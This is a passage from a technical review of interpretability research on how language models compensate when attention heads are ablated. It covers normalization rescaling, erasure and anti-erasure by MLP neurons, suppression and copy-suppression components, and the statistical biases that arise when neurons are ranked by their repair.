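| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | true | 1.023 | 1.157 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | false | 0.992 | 1.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | true | 0.997 | 0.926 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | false | 1.080 | 1.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | true | 0.996 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | false | 1.024 | 0.985 |

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the formula to one prominent unit per model, at two doses and for both kinds of statement, for twelve cases in total. In six, the change predicted from rescaling was in the wrong direction. In the other six, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. The maximum came from a Qwen neuron at the fourfold dose, whose contribution on true statements started at −2.86 and rose by 6.94. Rescaling could account for about 0.32 of that rise. At the natural dose, the largest share was 0.6%.

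All three units also went from opposing the answer to supporting it, on both true and false statements. The scale tracks the response poorly. For the Gemma unit on false statements, for example, g stayed between 1.08 and 1.10 at the natural dose and every higher dose, while the unit's contribution rose from 0.62 to 2.73.

The sign changes are the stronger evidence because rescaling alone cannot produce them, however large the ratio is. The percentages depend more on the choice of units. Rescaling can contribute at most |g − 1| times the original contribution, so it could account for a much larger share of the change in a unit that opposed the answer strongly but changed little than it does in these three. The audit also leaves out Mistral-7B-Instruct, the fourth model in the study.

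The 4.5% and the 2024 finding measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that rescaling hardly matters. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's change comes from the scale, while Rushing and Nanda measured how much the scale adds to the logit of the correct token, an amount that depends on everything left in the stream.

After the natural-dose swap on true statements, Llama still preferred the right answer by 1.44 logits. With a ratio of 1.023, the preference would have been about 1.41 if the scale had stayed fixed, so rescaling added roughly 0.03. The prominent Llama neuron added a similar amount, about 0.02, although rescaling explains none of that neuron's change because it has the wrong sign. Both contributions are tiny compared with the two or more logits that the swap removed.

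### Why a swap need not shrink the stream

The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output or replaced it with an unrelated one. Ahmad and colleagues inserted an opposite signal, and they argue that this affects the norm differently from a deletion.

If an intervention adds a vector Δ to the stream r, the new squared norm is

‖r + Δ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

Deleting a component's output h means Δ = −h, which usually shrinks the stream because the middle term is negative and outweighs the last one. Replacing h with −h means Δ = −2h, which doubles the middle term but quadruples the last one. Making that change four times as large, Δ = −8h, makes the middle term 8 times as large as under deletion and the last term 64 times as large. If the change is large enough, the last term outweighs the middle one and the stream grows.

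The next table shows this calculation for a stream with norm 100 and a component with norm 10, assuming the opposite signal is exactly −h and nothing downstream responds.

| Cosine between component and stream | g, deletion | g, natural swap | g, twofold swap | g, fourfold swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.822 |
| 0.3 | 1.026 | 1.043 | 1.043 | 0.928 |

In the first row, the component is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Deleting it shortens the stream, but reversing it does not, because −h is as long as h. In the second row, the natural swap shortens the stream more than deletion does, because the component contributed a larger part of the stream's length. A swap can therefore shorten the stream more or less than deletion does, depending on the alignment and the dose.

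The measured ratios show both patterns. Ahmad and colleagues swapped two neurons in Gemma and Qwen, and on true statements the stream grew with the dose and g fell well below 1. In Llama they swapped a single neuron with a smaller output, and on true statements the stream kept shrinking up to the fourfold dose. They add that the responding units also write into the stream, which lengthens it further.

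Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling is real when an experimenter deletes something, and they do not treat their audit as a refutation of the 2024 result. They state that the audit does not carry over to deletion, and they keep a frozen denominator as the control for any version of their experiment that uses it. The 4.5% figure comes from swaps in three models on one task, so we cannot infer from it how large the effect is when someone removes a head from Llama-3 or Gemma-2 on ordinary text.

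### Entropy neurons and models without LayerNorm

The self-repair formula can give an odd result for entropy neurons, which act mainly through the scale. If removing a neuron with no direct effect shortens the residual stream, all the logits grow in magnitude. The correct token's logit therefore rises if it is positive, and the formula gives positive self-repair even though no direct effect was lost.

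Stolfo and colleagues needed a way to tell such neurons apart from ordinary ones that merely happen to be large. They compared a neuron's total effect with its direct effect, which they obtained by holding the scale fixed, and computed

share through the scale = 1 − direct effect / total effect

A neuron that works only by rescaling has a share near 1. They chose not to measure the size of the effect through the scale instead, because a neuron that strongly boosts one particular token may also have a large output and so change the scale considerably, even though rescaling is not its main job. Similarly, an attention head can have a high rescaling ratio and still matter mainly for what it writes.

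Neurons that put most of their output into directions the unembedding ignores had the highest share of their effect passing through the normalization scale. Stolfo and colleagues computed how much output goes into those directions from the weights alone and measured the shares through interventions, so the agreement between the two is good evidence that these neurons act through the scale.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports an experiment that removed the three strongest such neurons, which it calls confidence neurons, from GPT-2 Medium. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by more than 3%, meaning it became more certain, while its loss changed by only 0.1%. This is consistent with a shorter residual stream and a larger LayerNorm multiplier. It also shows that changing the scale can alter a model's confidence with very little effect on how well it predicts.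 A gain in the correct token's logit from rescaling is therefore weak evidence that the model has recovered an ability.

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm offer another way to remove the scale. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gradually removed the LayerNorms from GPT-2 Small while fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens, a fraction of the original training data. Neither he nor the later project on the whole GPT-2 family trained a model from scratch without LayerNorm, so the results show only that an already trained model can work without it.

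In the converted models, the confidence neurons no longer have a scale to act on, which partly explains why these models are overconfident. When the experimenters removed the top three confidence neurons from the original GPT-2 Medium, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free version at about 2.785, but a gap of about 0.06 in loss remained, so something else had also changed during fine-tuning.

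An ablation in a LayerNorm-free GPT-2 cannot trigger rescaling, so any compensation must come from later heads and MLP layers. However, subtracting that compensation from the original model's self-repair would not isolate the effect of the scale, because the two models' other weights also differ. Freezing the scale in the original model isolates that effect better because every weight stays the same.

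### What freezing gains and what it costs

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation to guard against misleading ablations. They also suggest path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the model. They worry that an ablation can put the model into a state that no input would produce, and that its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

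Avoiding zero ablation is the easier of the two remedies, but it only partly solves the problem. For L11H2, mean and resample ablation still shrank the residual stream on more than 90% of the selected tokens. Switching methods also changes more than the scale, because mean and resample ablation replace the head's output with a plausible one.

In practice, the switch can still help almost as much as freezing. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads with other substitutes and the normalizations running freely:

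| Ablation | Scale | AUC for finding backups |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | free | 0.941 |
| Resample | free | 0.961 |
| Mean | free | 0.974 |
| Zero | frozen | 0.983 |

Replacing zeros with averages alone therefore produced most of the improvement seen with freezing. The table does not show how much of that improvement came from a steadier scale and how much from keeping the heads' constant output.

Freezing the scale removes rescaling completely. For a last-layer head in a parallel model, the change in logit then exactly equals the change in direct effect, regardless of what replaces the head's output. For earlier heads, any remaining compensation must come from components that changed their output. Running the same ablation with and without a frozen final scale also shows how much the scale contributed on each token, without the approximations in the formulas.

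Freezing the scale takes little compute, only one undisturbed run and one stored number per token for each LayerNorm. Storing the averages as well seems unnecessary, because when Gong and colleagues froze those too, the AUC was 0.978, slightly lower than with the denominators alone.

The more serious drawback of freezing the scale is that nobody uses a model with a frozen scale. Rescaling may be a side effect, but it happens every time the real model runs without the head, and it changes the model's output probabilities. An estimate of how much performance a model would lose from pruning a head should therefore let the scale change. Freezing the scale is better for finding out what the head contributed or which other heads took over.

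It also matters which scales an experimenter freezes. Only a matrix multiplication follows the final normalization, so freezing that scale just makes the logits linear in the stream. The earlier normalizations feed attention and MLP layers, which are nonlinear and normally receive vectors of a standard length (about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small before the learned gains). If an ablation shortens the stream by 5% and the scale is frozen, the next layer receives a vector of length 26.3, which never occurs in normal use. Freezing every LayerNorm can therefore introduce the kind of distortion it was supposed to prevent. Freezing the final scale alone is enough to separate out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described.

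## How neurons that oppose a head compensate for its removal

The compensation that remains when the final scale is frozen can arise in two ways. A later component may start to promote the correct token, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. Or a later component that was lowering the token's logit before the ablation may lower it less afterwards.

### Erasure and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the second possibility with two imaginary components. The earlier one adds x to a token's logit. The later one depends on the earlier one's output and adds −0.7x to the same logit, so together they add 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this partial cancellation erasure, a term they take from McGrath and colleagues.

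Zero-ablating the earlier component may leave the later one with nothing to cancel, so its −0.7x disappears too. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although the ablated component had a direct effect of x. By the formula, self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

The later component was already cancelling the 0.7x that counts as repair, so that amount was never part of the final logit, and nothing has taken over the earlier component's role. In this case, ablation fairly measures the earlier component's contribution to the prediction, while its direct effect overstates that contribution.

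Erasure requires that the later component oppose the earlier one because of what the earlier one wrote. Rushing and Nanda exclude the case where a third component, upstream of both, causes one to add x to the logit and the other to add −0.7x. The contributions in the undisturbed run are the same as in erasure, but removing the promoting component leaves the opposing one unchanged, so the logit falls by the full x and there is no self-repair.

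McGrath and colleagues compare complete erasure with backup in a toy model. Under complete erasure, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so the output is zero whether or not the earlier one is ablated. Under backup, the later component contributes nothing until the earlier one is ablated, then supplies the full missing amount. Ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so the formula gives full repair. The table compares all four cases, counting only the two components' contributions to the logit.

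| Case | Later component, before ablation | Logit before | Later component, after ablation | Logit after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial erasure | −0.7x | 0.3x | 0 | 0 | 0.7x |
| Complete erasure | −x | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |
| Backup | 0 | x | x | x | x |
| Common cause, no erasure | −0.7x | 0.3x | −0.7x | −0.7x | 0 |

A researcher has to look at the later component's contribution before the ablation to tell erasure from backup. Telling erasure from a common cause requires an ablation, because the first and last rows are identical before it.

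A negative direct effect alone is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and such effects are extremely common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested whether the components pushing down a token that lost out in the prediction had a special effect on that token. The comparisons included random vocabulary tokens and the same contributions with their signs shuffled. Thousands of components pushed down every token in every context, and the negative contributions mirrored the positive ones. A search for components that oppose the token a given head promotes most will therefore find many, whether or not they depend on the head.

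### Inside a single neuron

An MLP neuron performs erasure in three steps, which follow from the standard formula for a neuron, as given in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b_in)

output = activation × w_out

The neuron first takes a weighted sum of the entries of the normalized residual stream x, with weights w_in, and adds a bias. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ to get its activation. In GPT-2 and Pythia, σ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Finally, the neuron multiplies its output vector w_out by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

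A neuron can erase a head's contribution only if the head's output raises the neuron's weighted sum of inputs, that sum is high enough for the neuron to be active, and the neuron's output vector lowers the logit of the token that the head promotes.

Here is an invented example with a stream of two entries and no normalization. The first entry is the logit of the correct token. The head writes (1, 1), so its direct effect is 1, and the other components together write (4, 0). The neuron has input weights (0.5, 1), a bias of −1.5 and an output vector of (−0.4, 0.2). A researcher then zero-ablates the head.

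| Step | Head present | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stream that the neuron reads | (5, 1) | (4, 0) |
| Weighted sum plus bias | 2.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.0 | 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Activation after GELU | 1.95 | 0.35 |
| Neuron's direct effect on the correct token | −0.78 | −0.14 |
| Final logit | 4.22 | 3.86 |

The head's direct effect was 1, but the logit falls by only 0.36 when the head is removed. The other 0.64 is self-repair, and all of it comes from the neuron's weaker opposition. The neuron still lowers the token's logit a little after the ablation because the other components also feed into its weighted sum.

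The neuron's weights are the same in both columns, and only its input differs. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation works this way, with neurons that oppose a head in the intact model ceasing to do so when the head is removed.

The same neuron may not compensate for the head's removal on a different text. If other components lower its weighted sum by 4, the sum is −2 with the head and −3.5 without it, and the activation is close to zero either way. Removing the head then takes away almost the full logit, even though every weight is unchanged. Such differences could explain some of the variation in self-repair from token to token.

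A neuron can also compensate with the signs reversed. If the head's output lowers the neuron's weighted sum and the neuron's output vector raises the correct token's logit, removing the head switches the neuron on and the logit rises. This counts as backup because the neuron was not opposing the token before the head was removed.

In real models, removing the head also changes the scale of the normalization before the MLP, so the neuron's activation can change slightly even if the neuron is insensitive to the direction in which the head wrote.

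Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes only one of them through the nonlinearity and multiplies the results. All four models that Ahmad and colleagues studied use them. The sum that skips the nonlinearity can be negative, which usually makes the neuron's activation negative too. A gated neuron can therefore lower a token's logit on one text and raise it on another, so its output vector alone does not show which tokens it opposes.

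### Erasure by whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found erasure before anyone had traced it to neurons. For each factual prompt, they measured how much every attention layer and MLP layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated one layer, measured the contributions of all later layers again, and added up the changes. They repeated this for every layer of the 32-layer model.

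In the paper's examples, when an attention layer with a large direct effect was ablated, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This form of backup was the Hydra effect proper. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. The pattern of contributions across the MLP layers stayed the same, but the contributions were smaller.

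The shrinking is hard to explain by rescaling, since a ratio above 1 would have made the negative contributions larger.

Across the full set of prompts, compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight-line fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. The later layers responded more on prompts where the attention layer had contributed more, in nearly constant proportion. The 92% figure does not measure how much of the loss they restored.

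The source of the response also shifted with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more. By layer 22, the MLP response was a much better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had been erasing. The roughly 70% restoration they report for middle layers therefore includes attention changes as well as anti-erasure.

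The experiment meets the causal condition in one sense. McGrath and colleagues changed only the ablated layer, so any change in a later MLP must ultimately come from that layer. But the influence may be indirect, since an MLP layer could be responding to an attention layer that had itself responded to the ablation. Measurements of whole layers cannot easily separate direct from indirect influence.

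"The Hydra Effect" describes late MLP layers as a kind of negative feedback that turns down the most likely token. This makes direct effects harder to interpret, since a later layer may reliably undo part of what an attention layer writes. The paper also suggests that erasing MLPs may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because MLPs respond to the model's intermediate computations. It examines nothing smaller than a layer and names finer-grained analysis as the natural next step.

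### From layers to neurons

Rushing and Nanda took that step with L10H11, a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. This head is a clean case because, with parallel attention, the last MLP is the only MLP that reads its output, and no other layer comes between them. If the last MLP responds to the ablation, it must be responding to the head's output itself or to the resulting change of scale.

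The researchers ran the model on part of The Pile, resample-ablated the head and measured self-repair on each token. They kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. Because an MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs (plus a constant), they could calculate each neuron's direct effect before and after the ablation. For each selected token, they picked out the neuron, among 3,072, whose direct effect rose the most.

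On most of these tokens, that neuron's direct effect lowered the correct token's logit, but by less after the head was ablated, as in the worked example. Rushing and Nanda measured all direct effects with the original normalization scale, so rescaling by the final normalization cannot have produced the change.

In Pythia-160M, the layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, often by a lot. Someone who measured only the layer's total would conclude that it supported the prediction and might miss the erasure inside it. McGrath and colleagues could see erasure in whole layers because the opposing neurons in those layers outweighed the supporting ones on their prompts.

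Rushing and Nanda first chose tokens with unusually strong MLP repair, then took the most extreme neuron on each. Among 3,072 neurons, the direct effect of at least one would probably rise noticeably after almost any disturbance. The plot therefore cannot show how often anti-erasure occurs or how much it contributes overall.

A neuron's direct effect can rise because it stops opposing the token (anti-erasure) or starts promoting it (backup). Most of the selected neurons had been opposing the token, and the selection procedure gives no obvious reason to expect this. This is reasonable evidence that anti-erasure is more common than backup among the neurons that compensate most for this head's removal.

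A second experiment covered one late head in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B. Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by how much they repaired, and looked at their median direct effects before the ablation. In GPT-2 Small and the two Pythia models, the top repairing neurons mostly had negative medians. In Llama-7B, only the highest-ranked neuron did. Llama models use gated MLPs, whose neurons can switch sign from text to text, so a median may hide erasure that happens only on some texts. The other neurons in Llama-7B may also repair by some other means, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

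### Suppression neurons

Studies unrelated to head ablation had already found neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. Some neurons strongly lower the logits of a small, coherent group of tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis, and have little effect on most of the vocabulary. They called these suppression neurons, and used the term prediction neurons for those that raise the logits of such a group.

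In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network. In the last few layers, the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Suppression neurons are therefore plentiful in the last MLP layer, where Rushing and Nanda looked for anti-erasure.

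Suppression neurons are much more active when the token they suppress actually comes next. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of year tokens fires far more often just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Several neurons that raise that probability and several that lower it might together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

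We would expect this pattern of activity from neurons that perform erasure, but a common cause could also produce it. The neuron might respond to the signal that earlier heads wrote in favour of a year, and removing one of those heads would then weaken its opposition. But it might instead respond to the same clues in the text that the heads did, so that removing a head would not change its opposition. We cannot distinguish these explanations from activity on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues thought their neurons helped explain self-repair by MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda call the two potentially related, but neither study checked whether the neurons that repair a head also meet the definition of a suppression neuron.

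Rushing and Nanda also cite *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), an earlier study of suppression in a different part of the network. The study examined OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of these models, it found neurons that fire only when the current input token is one of a few variants of the same word. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. One fires on spellings of "weather" and promotes likely continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions".

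More than 80% of these neurons also suppress the token that activates them, so the "weather" neuron suppresses "weather". The residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing the next one, and Voita and colleagues interpret these neurons as helping to remove the old information. They believed this was the first known mechanism specialised for removing information from the stream.

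These neurons do something close to erasure, but they cancel the input token's own embedding. They provide little evidence about what happens when a late head that promotes the next token is removed. Voita and colleagues also inferred the suppression from activations and weights and did not test it by ablation.

### Copy suppression in attention heads

Attention heads can also perform erasure. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small that mainly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict by copying from the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war".

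The head's weights fit this description. When McDougall and colleagues gave it a query representing the prediction of a single token, it attended most strongly to that same token for about 96% of the vocabulary. When it attended to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in about 85% of cases.

If an ablation removes the components that were predicting "love", L10H7 attends less to the word and suppresses it less. This happens in the task with Mary and John, where L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, suppress the correct name after the name movers have promoted it. McDougall and colleagues replaced the input that these heads receive from the name movers with output from sentences about unrelated people. Both heads' attention had strongly favored the correct name, and this bias almost vanished. The suppression therefore depended on the name movers' output, as erasure requires.

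When the name movers were ablated, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components. The backup heads attended more to the correct name after the ablation, and they copied it instead of suppressing it.

The account of what triggers the suppression is incomplete. The part of the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit influenced L10H7's attention, as one would expect, but the rest of their output influenced it slightly more. McDougall and colleagues could not say what the rest represents.

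Heads that suppress copied tokens can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the copied token is still strongly predicted when the residual stream reaches L11H10, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

A head like L10H7 can suppress almost any word in the text, because what it writes depends on where it attends. But in a model without gated MLPs, an active neuron always suppresses the same tokens. A neuron that opposes a head's prediction of a year doesn't oppose the same head when it promotes a name, so different neurons would have to erase the head's output on different texts.

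## How few neurons do the work and how they vary between prompts

When a researcher removes an attention head, a handful of the thousands of neurons in the last MLP layer can supply most of that layer's repair on a given token. On a different text, different neurons usually do this. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure (the weakening of a neuron's opposition after an ablation) sparse, which here means that few neurons contribute much on any one prompt.

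### The four-model test

The experiment on late heads in four models used the same four heads throughout the analysis, chosen for their large average direct effect on text from The Pile. Layer numbers start at zero, so a model with 12 layers ends with layer 11.

| Model | Ablated head | Last layer | Neurons in the last MLP layer | Top 50 as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | L30H8 | 31 | 11,008 | 0.5% |
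| GPT-2 Small | L9H11 | 11 | 3,072 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-160M | L7H8 | 11 | 3,072 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | L17H4 | 23 | 4,096 | 1.2% |

For each head, they again kept the top 2% of tokens by direct effect and resample-ablated the head. They then measured how much each neuron's direct effect on the correct token rose, and divided that rise by the head's direct effect. If the head's direct effect is 0.5 and a neuron's rises from −0.08 to −0.03, the neuron has repaired 0.05, or 10% of the head's effect.

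Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons by this measure and plotted how often the neuron at each of the top 50 ranks repaired 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50% of the head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired 10% in over 40% of cases. An equal share of a complete repair among all 11,008 neurons would be about 0.009% each, so 10% is roughly 1,100 times that.

They considered condensing the plots into a single statistic, but decided that small changes to the experiment could easily alter it. They also observed informally that a few top neurons often accounted for the vast majority of the whole layer's repair.

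In this test they picked tokens by the head's direct effect before the ablation, so the choice does not favour strong repair by the last MLP layer. In their experiment with L10H11 in Pythia-160M, they had picked the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. Picking tokens by direct effect also avoids dividing by tiny direct effects, which can produce absurdly large percentages.

However, only the Llama head is in the second-to-last layer. Three layers separate L7H8 from the last layer of Pythia-160M, and five separate L17H4 from the last layer of Pythia-410M. Neurons in the last layer may therefore be responding to other components that had responded to the ablation, and the test does not count repair by neurons in the layers between.

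### Small changes that cancel

A few neurons can account for a layer's entire repair even if most of the change happens in other neurons. In an invented example, three neurons rise by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Another 600 neurons rise by 0.0005 each, and 600 more fall by the same amount. The small changes cancel, so the layer repairs 0.20, the sum of the three large rises. In absolute terms, however, the small changes add up to 0.60, so the three neurons make up only a quarter of the total change.

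Rushing and Nanda measured this total in the same four models. They ranked the neurons by self-repair and added up the absolute changes in direct effect in that order. In Llama-7B, the neurons ranked 2,000 to 9,000, nearly two thirds of the layer, contributed less than 15% of the total. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons contributed about half.

They suspect from these plots that roughly 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel but are not negligible in total. These percentages are rough readings of four curves. In Pythia-410M, it takes a thousand neurons to account for half of the change, so the changes are sparse only in the sense that a few are much larger than the rest.

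This cancelling can also make the sum of the top neurons' shares misleading. Rushing and Nanda point out that the sum can be well over 100% if many other neurons change in the opposite direction. They conclude that sparse anti-erasure is only one part of what the layer does.

Some of the top neurons may not be erasing. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron had a negative median direct effect, so there is no clear evidence of anti-erasure for the other 49 ranks.

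### Different neurons on different prompts

Rushing and Nanda returned to L10H11 to test whether the same neurons repair a head across different tokens. They took the 2% of tokens on which the model repaired this head the most and listed the ten last-layer neurons that repaired it most on each. No neuron made the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens.

No neuron filled one of the ten places on more than 16% of tokens, whereas a fixed set of ten would have appeared on all of them. Filling ten places on every token therefore takes at least 63 different neurons, and probably many more, since most neurons presumably appear less often than the most frequent one.

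The top ten neurons are far from a random selection, though. If every neuron were equally likely to make the top ten, each would appear there on about 0.3% of the tokens. The most frequent neuron appeared about 50 times as often. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, again informally, that the same neurons often repair at several points within one prompt.

Suppression neurons would explain this pattern, as Rushing and Nanda suggest. For example, a neuron that suppresses predictions of years could repeatedly compensate for an ablated head in a text full of dates but never do so in a recipe.

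Other researchers use "sparse" for a fixed set of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. That test repeats one kind of problem, while The Pile mixes code, dialogue, legal text and much else. A head's repairing neurons could therefore be fairly stable within one task even though they vary a lot across general text.

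### What ranking does to the top neurons

The four-model test ranks thousands of changes and reports the largest, which inflates the top values. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same problem in language model leaderboards, where sorting by score selects for lucky errors as well as ability. Rushing and Nanda do not correct for this inflation. The calculations below are not from their paper, and the noise levels in them are assumptions.

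The noise here consists of accidental changes, not measurement error, since a forward pass is usually deterministic. The unrelated text that supplies the substitute output may activate some neurons and not others, and the head's own output may overlap slightly with the input weights of neurons unrelated to its role.

If each of 3,072 neurons changed only by independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits, and none of them compensated, the largest rise would be about 0.035 logits on average, or 7% of a direct effect of 0.5. The 50th-largest would be about 0.021, or 4%, and the top 50 would add up to about two and a half times the head's direct effect. Exceeding the 1% or 2% threshold is therefore weak evidence that a neuron compensates, unless the noise is much smaller than this.

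The 10% threshold is harder to reach by chance, and with noise of 0.01 almost no neuron would reach it. For the top neuron in Llama-7B to reach it in 40% of cases, the noise would have to be about 0.013, or twice that if the direct effect were 1 instead of 0.5. But independent noise of 0.013 in each of 11,008 neurons would also make the layer's total vary by about 1.3 logits from one substitute to another, which is much larger than a direct effect of 0.5. Independent noise is therefore unlikely to explain the Llama result, though it could have inflated it.

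The other results can be compared with what equal, independent noise in every neuron would produce.

| Result | Reported | Expected from equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B: share of all change from ranks 2,000 to 9,000 | under 15% | 34% |
| Pythia-410M: share of all change from the top 1,000 | about 50% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M: share of tokens with a given neuron in the top ten | up to 16% | 0.3% |

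In all three, a few neurons matter more than they would if every neuron were equally noisy. But neurons are not equally noisy. One that is often active or has a long output vector may rank near the top after almost any disturbance, even if it is unrelated to the head. A researcher could check this by ablating another head of similar size and seeing whether the same neurons rank highest.

A simpler check would use the existing data to compare the top neuron's rise with the biggest fall on the same token. Noise should produce falls as large as the rises, so if the top neuron's rise is usually much larger, noise is not the main cause.

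### Neurons that started low

Ranking by the size of the rise also favours neurons that started low, which could make ordinary neurons look like erasers. Suppose a neuron's direct effects before and after the ablation both vary around zero by the same amount. A neuron picked for a rise of 0.04 will then, on average, have gone from −0.02 to +0.02. If the two values have a correlation of 0.9, about four in five of the top neurons among 3,072 will have started negative, even with no systematic erasure.

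The negative starting values that Rushing and Nanda found for L10H11 are therefore weaker evidence of erasure than they appear. The values after the ablation are more informative, because this kind of chance should usually leave the top neurons positive, whereas Rushing and Nanda describe neurons that were still negative but less so.

Uniform weakening of the layer could produce that pattern too, but it cannot explain why the layer's total support for the correct token rose on the tokens chosen for the analysis. If the ablation reduced every neuron's activation by 5%, the strongest opponent of the correct token would show the largest rise and would still be negative. The supporting neurons would also lose 5%, and because the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, its total would have fallen. The loss of opposition must therefore have been selective,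 at least on those tokens.

The reported shares of the top neurons are probably too high, but it is still likely that a few neurons change much more than the others and that some of them really stop opposing the correct token. The 16% figure may be too low, because if noise determines whether a neuron ranks tenth or eleventh, the top ten will vary between tokens more than the neurons that actually do the repair.

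### Held-out selection and joint freezing

The usual remedy is to choose the neurons on one set of data and measure them on another. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about models' explanations of themselves, warns that choosing a site by an intervention's outcome biases the later test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

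If a researcher picked ten repairing neurons on half of The Pile and measured them on the other half, they might repair very little because different prompts involve different neurons. It would be better to rank the neurons on a token using one unrelated text as the substitute, then measure the top ones on the same token using another. A rise that came only from the first text would then disappear.

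This would not remove accidental overlaps between the head's output and a neuron's weights, because the head's original output is the same in both runs. To rule those out, the researcher could choose neurons using half the tokens of one kind, such as years, and test them on the rest. If the neurons chosen for years also repaired on the held-out years but not on names, that would be good evidence for the suppression-neuron explanation.

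Joint freezing means holding a set of neurons at their clean activations while ablating the head. If the neurons produce the repair, the logit should fall further than it does without freezing. Neurons in the last MLP layer do not receive each other's outputs, and only the final normalization follows them. With the normalization scale fixed, freezing these neurons therefore removes exactly the sum of their changes in direct effect, which the researcher already knows. Joint freezing is more useful in earlier layers, where later components can respond to the frozen neurons. In any layer, the frozen set also needs to be compared with random sets of the same size.

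Gong and colleagues ran such tests on attention heads. After removing the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, they froze the eight heads that their method ranked highest. The model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight, though the random sets varied a lot. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for 16 whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead, their method no longer found the backup heads (its AUC was 0.40, worse than guessing). The response therefore depended on which heads were missing, and a comparable control for neurons would need to show the same dependence.

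They also scored heads on one set of prompts and measured each head's repair on another set by freezing it. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the rankings agreed in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. If neurons behave similarly, a ranking from one set of prompts will poorly predict the ranking on another, even if the effect is real.

### Later evidence on single neurons

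No later study appears to have repeated the ranking of neurons in these four models or extended it to newer ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families. But they studied attention, MLP and whole transformer layers, not single neurons. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and absent from GPT-2, so it is probably not the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda found in GPT-2 Small's last layer.

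Stolfo and colleagues did find single neurons that respond to missing heads. When they ablated induction heads in GPT-2 Small, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, most of the entropy neurons they tracked became much less active. When they replaced the heads' outputs with their average during repetition, the activations stayed close to normal, with one neuron falling only from about 9 to about 8. The neurons were mostly responding to the general signal that a sequence was repeating rather than to the particular token the heads predicted. Resample ablation can remove both signals, so some of the neurons that change after it may have no connection to the predicted token. However, entropy neurons have little direct effect, so they would rarely rank high in Rushing and Nanda's test.

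Ahmad and colleagues ran the closest later test. They criticise earlier studies for ablating first and then sorting components by how much they changed. Using the weights alone, they selected neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they fixed the list before intervening.

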